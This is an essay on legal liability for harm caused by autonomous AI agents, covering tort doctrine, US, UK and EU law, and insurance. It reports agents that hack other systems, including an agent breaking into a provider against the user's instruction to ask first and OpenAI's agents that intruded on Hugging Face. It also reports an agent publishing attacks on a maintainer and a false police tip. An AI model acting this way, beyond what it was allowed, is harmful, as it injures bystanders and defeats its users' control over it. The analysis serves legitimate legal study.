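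The attack on the software maintainer has three stages: delegating a lawful but very open-ended task, writing the attack, and publishing it without review. Yao expects an untidy record of configuration files, scheduled tasks, comments, drafts and publication times. The operator's share of the responsibility depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer could still bear most of the responsibility for letting the agent publish claims about real people without review.

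I don't expect the operator to escape liability entirely in a case like this. An agent allowed to blog with minimal instructions will eventually write about someone, and reading a post before it goes out takes a few minutes. Under Hand's formula, that is a small burden compared with the serious harm it could prevent.

### Objections, and the appeal of vague instructions

Employees often cause accidents while working for their employers' benefit, and the employers pay. If Alice had sent a human assistant who broke into an office to fetch her card, a court could ask whether the break-in was part of the job, even though she never authorised it. That question doesn't arise if the court treats the agent as a contractor, so the choice of comparison settles much of the case before anyone reads the agent's log. The contractor comparison fits users' lack of control over an agent's methods, but a user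 can also interrupt the agent, change its instructions and withdraw its access at any moment, which is closer to an employer's power.

A victim can also sue a human contractor. For an agent, Yao puts the developer and deployer in that position, although they did not choose the agent's methods either. People on a frolic have purposes of their own, but an agent's strange behaviour doesn't necessarily show that it does. Its recorded subgoals may also not reliably show why it acted, so a court could have trouble telling a new goal from a bizarre way of pursuing the old one.

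The contractor rule may also reward users for not supervising. A shop owner who writes detailed instructions controls how the agent does its work and so looks like an employer, while one who types "keep everything up to date" and leaves it unsupervised looks like a client. If only the careful owner risks liability, owners will learn to give as few instructions as possible.

Experiments suggest that people take advantage of this kind of vagueness. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports thirteen studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people earned more by reporting higher die rolls, so they could cheat for money. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and about 75% were when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to do the reporting. When they only set the machine a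 goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get it to cheat without telling it to, 12% to 16% were honest.

The stakes were small, and cheating an experimenter is different from carelessly exposing a neighbour to a fault. The participants who chose profit also probably knew what the result would be, whereas a user who gives an agent a vague instruction may not. Still, the gap between 75% and 16% is large enough to make me doubt any rule that leaves a user better off for specifying only the goal. The same studies found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions, so a machine is less likely than a person to object to a vague or improper request.

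Under existing contractor law, clients can be liable for carelessly choosing a contractor, and often for work that is inherently dangerous. Treating AI agents like contractors should therefore protect users only from liability for the agent's methods. Users should still be liable for carelessly choosing an agent, giving it too much access or setting a goal without obvious limits. An open-ended instruction would then be evidence of carelessness when its dangers were plain. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes a related rule for criminal law, which would hold users responsible for risks that are common knowledge and for knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards.

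Yao's method also relies on evidence that the likely defendant controls. Yao argues that courts should treat missing, altered or badly designed logs as evidence of a defective product, and may shift the burden of proof to the company that kept them. This rule seems right for deployers, who can decide what to record. It would be harsh on a private user running an open-source agent at home, who may not know that a log exists.

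Yao accepts that users may get used to confirmation gates and approve everything. A deployer shouldn't be able to transfer its fault to the user by adding a prompt that it knows people ignore. An informed choice to use autonomous mode, however, can increase the user's share. Yao's method rests mainly on American law, and Yao has not yet tested it against court decisions.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would look more at how the system works than at what the user and the agent planned together. They use the system's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. They then map how each person and company contributed to the harm. Their approach could help when a user's instructions reveal little, or when one agent has set several others to work. The user of an agent will often be the human nearest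 to a failure. Mukherjee and Chang warn that when the failure is complicated, the nearest human may be blamed, however little control that person had.

### The law in late 2026

California's AB 316, signed on 13 October 2025, is the most direct statute. It stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. The bill was partly a response to cases in which chatbots had encouraged children to hurt themselves, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

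The law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Lee and colleagues point out that it is narrow and does not create liability without fault. If the neighbour sued the shop owner in California, the owner could not defend themselves by saying that the agent had decided to keep the shop running. They could still argue that they had taken ordinary care, that they could not have foreseen the fault, or that the deployer was mostly to blame.

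That makes Yao's frolic argument hard for a Californian user to rely on, because "the agent abandoned my task and did something else" is very close to the excuse that AB 316 forbids. The user would have to use the same facts to show that nobody in their position could have foreseen what the agent did, or that the developer's design was at fault. This restriction is useful because it directs attention to what the user knew and did.

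On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which covers harm that nobody intended. Six barristers drafted it. The statement is not law, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes.

The statement treats people's misuse of AI differently from an AI's autonomous acts. A knife manufacturer is not usually liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation, and an AI developer will often be in the same position when a criminal misuses its model. But when the AI itself does something harmful, the developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement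 on liability for AI harms* (2026) summarises both points and adds that much will depend on how autonomous the system was and how closely someone supervised it, or should have.

In Alice's case, foreseeability depends on what "acts of the kind" means. After the incidents of 2026, her agent's developer would struggle to call "hacking to get past an obstacle" unforeseeable, but almost any act is unforeseeable when described as narrowly as "breaking into this provider for a fitness class". The broader description seems fairer, since a developer can guard against hacking in general without knowing who the victim will be.

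The taskforce also thought careless users and makers of narrowly targeted applications were more likely to be liable for foreseeable harm than companies that build general-purpose models. Developers may still owe duties to outsiders. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* notes that a developer might take on a duty by issuing software updates, or become liable by creating a "source of danger". Both grounds could apply to an agent that installs updates on a shared server.

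According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the final version covers two topics more fully than the draft: duties that a business cannot delegate, and cases where carelessness was only one of several causes. Courts may reduce damages when claimants contributed to their own loss. Pinsent Masons says that what counts as reasonable skill and care with AI will change over time. A shop owner who acted reasonably in 2026 might therefore be careless to do the same thing in 2028.

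The May 2026 paper from the group that Singapore's IMDA convened reached fewer conclusions. It recognised that breach, causation and foreseeability are hard to prove when nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted. Solicitors Journal raises the question of what reasonable care means when the deployer cannot really predict a system's behaviour. Part of the answer is that people can take care without predicting each act, by limiting what the system can reach, as a farmer fences in a bull. The journal's review found no court decision directly about harm from an AI agent, so all of these views remain predictions of what judges will do.

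In autumn 2026, the US had no general federal liability law for agents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable for what they build was the best guarantee of safety. But Stanciuc reports that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, warned that no one might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, but such a warning gives the victim no legal grounds to sue.

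Senator Josh Hawley favours new legislation, which puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make agents' operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking, Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. According to 葉, operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking, and developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that it could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place.

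Alice would probably not be liable under this bill, even if "operator" includes private users, because she did not know that her agent would hack anyone. Her agent's developer would have to show that its safeguards were reasonable. This divides responsibility according to what each of them could have known and done. But the bill covers only hacking, so it would not help the shop owner's neighbour.

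A broader Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would make developers liable for failing to take reasonable care in designing their products, according to the text on congress.wiki. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* explains that the bill counts people who use AI for their own personal purposes as deployers, so both Alice and the shop owner would qualify. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate bill could bring sweeping changes to AI liability* describes a Senate proposal under which deployers who substantially modify a product or intentionally misuse it would face the same liability as developers. Contract terms that unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable, which could remove some of the caps and indemnities that now leave users to pay for harm.

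Representative Lori Trahan released a draft in October that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Under it, a developer could be liable even if it had taken reasonable care.

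## After a harm: who pays when nobody was careless?

Suppose the neighbour sues over its $30,000 loss and the evidence shows that the developer, the deployer and the owner all took reasonable care. The neighbour loses the case, because the victim bears the loss when neither side was negligent (Shavell 2005). If courts set the standard of care correctly and everyone meets it, courts find nobody negligent and victims bear all the harm that remains. In the server example, that harm averages $150 for every installation in which the agent would choose option B.

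A legislature or court that dislikes this result can move the loss to the user, the developer or deployer, an insurer or a fund.

### A ship, a storm and a dock

In one old case, a careful party had to pay. On 27 November 1905, the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, as a storm built. By ten at night, the ship was empty and the wind was blowing at fifty miles an hour. The crew signalled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced each rope that broke or wore through, sometimes with a thicker one. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, and the dock's owners sued for $1,200. A jury awarded them $500.

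In *R. C. Vincent and Another v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota found that a ship's crew had shown "good judgment and prudent seamanship". It still made the shipowner pay for damage to a dock, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship in a way that damaged the dock. The judges compared the case to that of a starving man, who may take food without moral guilt but should pay for it when he can.

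The court added that the shipowner would have owed nothing if the storm had disabled the ship and thrown it against the dock, or if the ropes had broken without negligence and the ship had struck another boat. Judge Lewis dissented because he thought the damage was an inevitable accident, since the master could not safely have left the dock.

Option B is like replacing the ropes. The agent keeps the shop running to save the owner $4,000, and the neighbour's system takes the risk. But a fault that reached the neighbour before the agent had any choice would be like the disabled ship, and under *Vincent* the neighbour would recover nothing. The case therefore covers only the residual harm that someone directs at a bystander to save the user's property. It also involved a crew who worked for the shipowner and decided on the spot, whereas the deployer may have written the agent's rule months earlier.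 The court's reasoning still suggests that the owner should pay, because the owner kept the $4,000. A deployer that chose option B without telling the owner should share the bill.

If the owner will certainly compensate the bystander, the agent may choose option B, which also costs the owner less on average. Under the rule proposed earlier, the agent counted a bystander's loss double and so closed the shop, but the reason for counting it double no longer applies when the owner bears the loss.

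In practice, some victims will never collect. Let *q* be the share who get paid in full. Counting only the unpaid losses double, option B has a weighted cost of:

$3,000 × *q* + $6,000 × (1 − *q*)

This is less than $4,000 if *q* is above two-thirds. The cap in the same rule is stricter: it forbids a 1% chance of costing one bystander more than $10,000. The chance of an unpaid $30,000 loss is 10% × (1 − *q*), so the cap is met only if more than nine in ten victims are compensated.

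Payment does not justify option B if the fault could injure someone or do other harm that money cannot repair. The starving man may take a loaf and pay later, but he may not kill for one, even if he compensates the family. A promise to pay also does not justify option B if the owner cannot find $30,000, because the neighbour has then been forced to make a loan that will not be repaid. A deployer can guard against this by letting the agent choose option B only for owners whose insurance or deposit would cover the neighbour's loss.

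### How much people use a risky agent

*Vincent* involved an emergency, but Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives a separate argument for liability without fault that applies to ordinary use. Negligence law regulates how carefully people do something, but mostly not how often they do it. According to *Sharing Residual Liability*, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year is about ten times as likely to have an accident as someone who drives 1,000. Yet under negligence law, a careful driver who goes out on a whim pays nothing for the extra danger to pedestrians.

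Suppose the owner gains $100 from each installation that the agent carries out unsupervised, after paying for all reasonable precautions, and each installation causes strangers an average of $150 in harm. Under a negligence rule, the careful owner keeps the $100 and pays nothing, even though each installation creates a combined loss of $50. Under strict liability, the owner would pay an average of $150 to gain $100, and so would stop the unsupervised installations.

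Shavell's 2005 survey puts this in general terms. Let *z* be the number of times someone does the risky thing, *b*(*z*) the total benefit, *x* the cost of care each time, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident with that much care, and *h* the harm. The best result for everyone together comes from maximising:

*b*(*z*) − *z*[*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*]

Under strict liability, people keep using an agent until the benefit of one more use falls to *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, the full cost. Under negligence, they continue until it falls to *x*, because they never pay for the expected harm.

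Strict liability does not have to stop all use of an agent. Suppose the owner is considering four unsupervised updates this month, which are worth different amounts after subtracting the cost of care.

| Update | Gain to the owner | Expected cost to strangers | Owner's choice under negligence | Owner's choice under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent security fix | $500 | $150 | Install | Install |
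| Payment system upgrade | $220 | $150 | Install | Install |
| Faster search | $100 | $150 | Install | Wait |
| New colour scheme | $30 | $150 | Install | Wait |
| Overall gain | | | $250 | $420 |

A court that saw these figures might call the last two installations careless. But it would have to know what each update was worth to this owner, which courts can seldom find out. Strict liability leaves that judgement to the owner.

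Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, thinks courts have more room than this suggests. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, he replies to Gabriel Weil's claim that negligence law cannot be applied to the decision to build or release a dangerous model. He cites a 1951 case in which Lord Reid, a judge in the House of Lords, said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. He doubts that a jury would forgive a developer for releasing a model whose dangerous behaviour was impossible to prevent. Yet he accepts that courts would not question a truck driver's choice of a longer, prettier route. A shop owner's decision to install a new colour scheme tonight is more like choosing the prettier route than releasing a dangerous model, so Shavell's argument is stronger for users than for developers.

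Strict liability can also stop activities that do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan objects that it makes people pay all the costs of an activity even when others get part of the benefit. If the faster search came with a security patch worth $80 to the shop's customers and neighbours, the update would be worth $180 in total. Strict liability would still stop it, leaving everyone together $30 worse off. An English court took the opposite view in 1880, holding that a machine ought to be suppressed if its profits could not pay for the damage it did. Neither position fits every update. A public subsidy for urgent security fixes would meet Ramakrishnan's objection without making strangers pay for cosmetic updates, such as new colour schemes.

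Liability rules also affect how victims behave. Under strict liability, pedestrians who take care when crossing have no financial reason to walk less, because drivers pay for their injuries. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on how careful the two sides were can lead both sides to choose the right amount of activity. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit. On the server, it is the agent user's, because the neighbour does not know that the agent exists and cannot plan around it. Once every firm on the server runs an agent and knows that the others do, the case for strict liability between them weakens, as it does under Fletcher's idea of reciprocal risks.

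### Making the user pay

American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are uncommon and that remain dangerous even when everyone takes care. Giving an agent full control of a shared server might meet both conditions while few firms do it. As more firms do, the total danger to strangers grows, but the legal case for strict liability weakens because the activity is no longer uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. If he is right, users' strict liability should depend on how much harm remains after reasonable care.

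Vicarious liability seems a more natural way to make the user pay, since people give tasks to agents much as employers give them to employees. But an employer pays only if the employee has committed a wrong. Suppose a human technician on the night shift had kept the shop running after judging that $3,000 of expected harm was less than $4,000. If a court found that decision reasonable, neither the technician nor the owner would owe the neighbour anything under these rules. Replacing the technician with software does not change that. Vicarious liability therefore mostly fails to cover residual harm, which is the kind at issue here.

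The doctrine has more effect when an agent does something that would be a deliberate wrong if a person did it. This can be hard on users. Alice, for example, might have to pay for the break-in even though she told her agent to ask first. If the wrong is unrelated to the task, the victim may get nothing. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds someone in an unrelated exchange. Treating the fraud as part of the agent's job would stretch the doctrine a long way.

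He also doubts that courts could decide when software has been "negligent". They might compare its error rate with that of careful professionals. But if nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, its error rate becomes the professional standard, so the model can never fall below that standard. For a general assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down, there may be no sensible comparison group.

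Ramakrishnan acknowledges one advantage of vicarious liability. It can cover the purely financial losses that negligence law usually leaves out. If a stock trader's parrot escapes and someone loses money by following its apparent tips, the trader owes nothing. Under the existing rules, a developer whose agent defrauds someone would also owe nothing, even if it had been careless. An employer, by contrast, is liable for a fraud that an employee commits in the course of the job. Ramakrishnan would fill the gap by giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents that do what would be a crime or deliberate tort if a person did it. That would help the victims of careless developers, but victims would still bear the loss when the developer had been careful.

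### Who can avoid the harm most cheaply

Calabresi, who wrote "The Decision for Accidents", also suggested asking which party could have avoided an accident at the lowest cost. Shavell noted in a 2005 survey that this test assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. The test can mislead when several parties must each do something to prevent it.

Suppose that isolating the shop's software from the rest of the server would stop faults from spreading. The owner would have to pay a technician $200 each time. The neighbour could move to its own server, but has no reason to because it does not know about the danger. The developer could build the isolation into the agent once, for $50,000. If 10,000 shops each use the agent for one installation a week, that cost comes to about ten cents per installation over a year, to prevent $150 of expected harm.

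A developer that knew this and did nothing would be careless, so negligence law could already deal with it. The test matters more for precautions that nobody has discovered yet. An owner who installs weekly sees two or three faults a year, too few to learn much from, while the developer could see 26,000 a year. If the developer has to pay for residual harm, it has a reason to study those faults and learn how to prevent some of that harm. Shavell similarly argues that strict liability rewards careful behaviour that courts cannot easily observe and so cannot include in the standard of care, such as how often a driver checks the mirror.

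Users still have a reason to limit the risk when the developer or deployer pays for the harm, because the price rises. In Shavell's example, if taxi drivers must compensate every pedestrian they hit, competition leads them to raise fares by the expected cost of accidents, and people take fewer rides. Likewise, a deployer that must pay strangers $150 per installation would have to charge about $150 more, and an owner who gains only $100 would stop without anyone having to sue them. But this works only if the price depends on use. Under a flat subscription of $20 a month, an owner who installs updates every night pays no more than one who installs them twice a year.

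The user's own loss, such as the $4,000 from option A, raises a different problem. Shavell argues that when customers know how risky each seller's product is, the liability rule makes no difference, because they will pay more for a safer one. If they know only the average risk, a seller gains nothing by being safer than its rivals. He concludes that courts should then reject the defence of assumption of risk, even though the customers knew there was a danger. People comparing agents are usually in that position, because they have heard that agents make mistakes but cannot tell whose agent makes the fewest.

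Ramakrishnan's strongest objection to strict liability for developers concerns disasters. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model. The safer release has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the more profitable one has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a developer that chose the safer release might convince a jury that it took reasonable care, and so avoid bankruptcy. This is a good reason not to rely on strict liability for catastrophes. It matters little for a $30,000 fault, which a large developer can easily pay for.

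The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

### Liability for defective products

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, in some cases without proof of carelessness. In 2025 a federal court in Florida treated an AI chatbot as a product in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but American law has not settled whether AI systems in general count as products.

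Ramakrishnan accepts that some strict product liability for AI may be justified. But one of the two problems he sees for bystanders is that it applies only to products a company has sold or commercially distributed. It does not cover models a developer uses internally, stolen models, or most models given away without a commercial motive.

The other is its focus on customers. American courts have let bystanders sue since 1969, but one common test is whether the product was as safe as its consumers would expect. In a case about a bomb made from fertiliser, a court dismissed a victim's claim because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. The owner in the server example expects the agent to keep the shop running, so a court that considered only the owner's expectations might find that option B was the agent working as intended. A better test would be whether the agent was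 as safe as the neighbour could expect.

Ramakrishnan would rather make negligence easier to prove. When an agent plainly malfunctions, he would let the jury infer from the malfunction alone that the developer was careless. Anat Lior similarly told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault without examining the underlying data. Ramakrishnan's rule would help many victims who cannot read an agent's logs. But a developer that could prove it had been careful would still win, and the victim would bear the loss.

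European law already uses a broader test of safety. The new EU product liability directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect, whether or not that person bought it. Victims can ask courts to order companies to disclose evidence, and courts can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A company cannot use its contract terms to avoid liability to the victim.

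Axios reports that the directive will make it easier for people to seek compensation. It would not help the neighbour, though, because only natural persons can claim. A sole trader could claim for an injury, but not for property used exclusively for business or data used for professional purposes. Lost sales are covered only if they result from a kind of harm that the directive covers.

Under the directive, a private customer whose family photographs Alice's agent destroyed could claim compensation, but the cloud provider could not claim for its downtime. A customer whose private documents became public would have to rely on other laws, because the directive does not cover a breach of privacy as such. It does cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm.

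The directive also requires a defect, so it does not cover all residual harm. A court could decide that an agent with a very low failure rate is as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, even though it occasionally hurts someone. Companies can normally also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge, although member states may remove this defence. The directive exempts software that someone develops and supplies free of charge outside a commercial activity, including some open-source agents. It does not make ordinary users liable, but a user who substantially changes an agent and then supplies it to others could legally become its manufacturer.

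### What the law does about cars

The rules for car accidents are much older and more complete. In Germany, the keeper of a vehicle must pay, up to fixed limits, when its operation kills or injures someone or damages property, even if nobody drove badly. The keeper is whoever runs the vehicle for their own purposes and bears its costs, usually the owner, and so is in a similar position to an AI agent's user. The main exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event, which would not normally include a software fault. The keeper must have insurance, and the victim can claim directly from the insurer.

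In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to find out whether the software, a sensor or the owner was to blame. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Both a passenger like Jerry and a bystander like Janey can claim. But the insurer can refuse to cover an insured person's own injury if it resulted from software changes the policy prohibited, or from their failure to install an update they knew was safety-critical.

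The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and can lose the protection if they do not take over when the car gives a valid signal to do so. The 2018 Act deals with compensation separately.

| | Who pays the victim first | What the victim must show | Main gap for the server's neighbour |
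|---|---|---|---|
| German vehicle keepers | The keeper or the keeper's insurer | That operating the vehicle caused the damage | Purely financial loss |
| British self-driving cars | The insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | Purely financial loss |
| EU product liability | The manufacturer, or sometimes an importer or other supplier | A defect that caused the harm | Firms cannot claim, and business data do not count |

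The British arrangement suits agents best because the victim can be paid without waiting for the dispute over who was at fault. A version for agents could make the deployer's insurer pay the victim, then let it recover the money from a developer whose software was defective or an owner who ignored a warning. When nobody was careless and there was no defect, the insurer would bear the loss, and premiums would spread it among the deployer's customers. However, any of these car rules, copied word for word, would leave out most of what agents do, because cars mainly cause injuries and property damage, while an agent can cost a firm $30,000 in sales without causing either.

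Other proposals would also remove the individual insurer. Bloomberg Law's *Driverless Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* sets out a plan for a US national fund that would compensate people for bodily injury without proof of fault, paid for by charges on the makers of highly automated vehicles. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's fund would collect from users instead. Manufacturers would pass the charges on to buyers, so the choice matters less than it appears, but a charge on manufacturers is easier to collect and to vary with each product's safety record.

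However, strict liability for manufacturers might not make self-driving cars safer. Shavell (2020), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, models a world in which all cars drive themselves. In that model, making manufacturers strictly liable tends to leave accident risks the same as they would be with no liability. He proposes that whoever is strictly liable pay the damages to the state. The model's result may not apply to AI agents, since the travellers in it all use the technology but the neighbour does not. Paying the state would also give the neighbour no compensation and little reason to report the fault.

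### Insurance in 2026

Liability insurance pays what the insured person legally owes. If the law makes owners liable only for carelessness, a careful owner owes nothing, and neither does the owner's insurer. Telling users to buy insurance does not help a bystander who suffers a loss when nobody was careless, unless the law also makes someone liable without fault. The neighbour could insure its own business against interruptions, but it would then pay premiums for a risk that other people's agents create.

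Under strict liability, owners would see in their insurance premiums what their agents cost other people. An owner who installs weekly imposes 52 × $150 = $7,800 of expected harm a year, so an insurer would have to charge more than that. If unsupervised installation gains the owner only 52 × $100 = $5,200 a year, the quote alone gives the owner a reason to stop. An insurer could also give a large discount to owners whose software is isolated from the rest of the server.

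Insurers may not want this business. Since January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies, which cover claims for injury and property damage. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover. Businesses that have relied on policies that don't mention AI may find an exclusion added at renewal.

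Other companies sell insurance for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the Canadian firm Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when an AI system makes errors or performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly the same year, audits agents against its own safety standard as a basis for insuring them. These products mainly protect businesses that sell or use AI. Whether they also protect a stranger harmed by the AI depends on the policy's wording and on whether the law makes the policyholder liable.

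An incident in July 2026 showed how unsettled the market was. OpenAI said its models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and called the incident "unprecedented", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that some 700 agents coordinated the intrusion over several days without human instruction. This is probably the incident the Senate discussed in September, for which a later report gave a figure of about 1,200 agents.

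The insurance press reacted quickly. In *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company*, Garlick (2026) asked whether cyber insurance was ready. Two days later, experts warned that such attacks could make claims more frequent (Snape 2026). By late August, Rosanes had concluded that standard cyber policies did not make clear who is liable when one AI system hacks another without instructions. Claims Journal reported that interest in AI exclusions was already growing before the intrusion became public.

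Cyber policies are usually written for attacks by outside criminals. When an insured company's own agent does the hacking, the company's insurer has to decide whether it was an attack, an accident or a deliberate act by the company, because policies commonly treat these differently. Hugging Face's insurer would have an easier decision, since Hugging Face suffered a break-in whichever of these it was. After paying the claim, that insurer could try to recover the money from OpenAI.

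In other respects this was an unusually simple case, because OpenAI had built the models and was running them itself, so there was no separate user to blame, and it could afford to pay. Even so, American product liability would probably not apply. Ramakrishnan uses the escape of an internally deployed model to show that companies can cause harm without selling anything, and Hugging Face would have to rely on negligence or some other claim. Axios notes that more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident. Those documents could help show whether anyone was careless.

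### Users who cannot pay or cannot be found

Strict liability gives users with few assets much less reason to be cautious. Suppose the owner's business is worth $10,000 and would close if it faced a larger claim. The owner's expected cost per installation is then 0.05 × 0.10 × $10,000 = $50. Since the owner gains $100, unsupervised use is still profitable, and strangers bear the other $100 of expected harm.

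Compulsory insurance corrects this, because the insurer must pay the full $30,000 and will charge for that risk in advance. Insurance would make little sense for an agent that only reads a calendar, but it could be required for agents that can spend large sums or change shared systems. The deployer could keep those powers switched off until the user has cover. Alternatively, the deployer could buy one policy for all its customers, which is cheaper to run and leaves no gap when a customer forgets to renew.

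Some users will be impossible to trace. A car can be traced by its number plate, but the neighbour may see only that something on the server failed. Even if it learns that an agent was responsible, the agent may have used a temporary account or run on a private computer. A deployer normally knows who its customers are, so if it has to pay first, the neighbour needs to identify only the product. The neighbour would still need a record connecting the agent to the fault, and the deployer should have to keep one.

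Liability can give developers a reason to avoid such records. Ramakrishnan compares a model that people can reach only through the developer's servers, which can log its use, with one that anyone can download. It is harder to prove which downloaded model did the damage. Under strict liability, a developer that expects to pay for every traceable harm may prefer the untraceable form of release. Under negligence, choosing it without a good reason could count as careless. Courts could also discourage that choice under strict liability by presuming that the developer's model caused the harm when the developer's own choices destroyed the evidence.

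Such a presumption doesn't help when someone runs a free AI agent at home and disappears. Britain has long handled hit-and-run drivers through the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which every motor insurer must help fund. It compensates victims of uninsured and untraced drivers, with some limits on property claims. A similar body for agents could collect a levy from the companies that sell them and pay people who can show that an agent harmed them but not whose it was. Careful users would then pay a little towards harm caused by people who can't be identified, as careful drivers already do.
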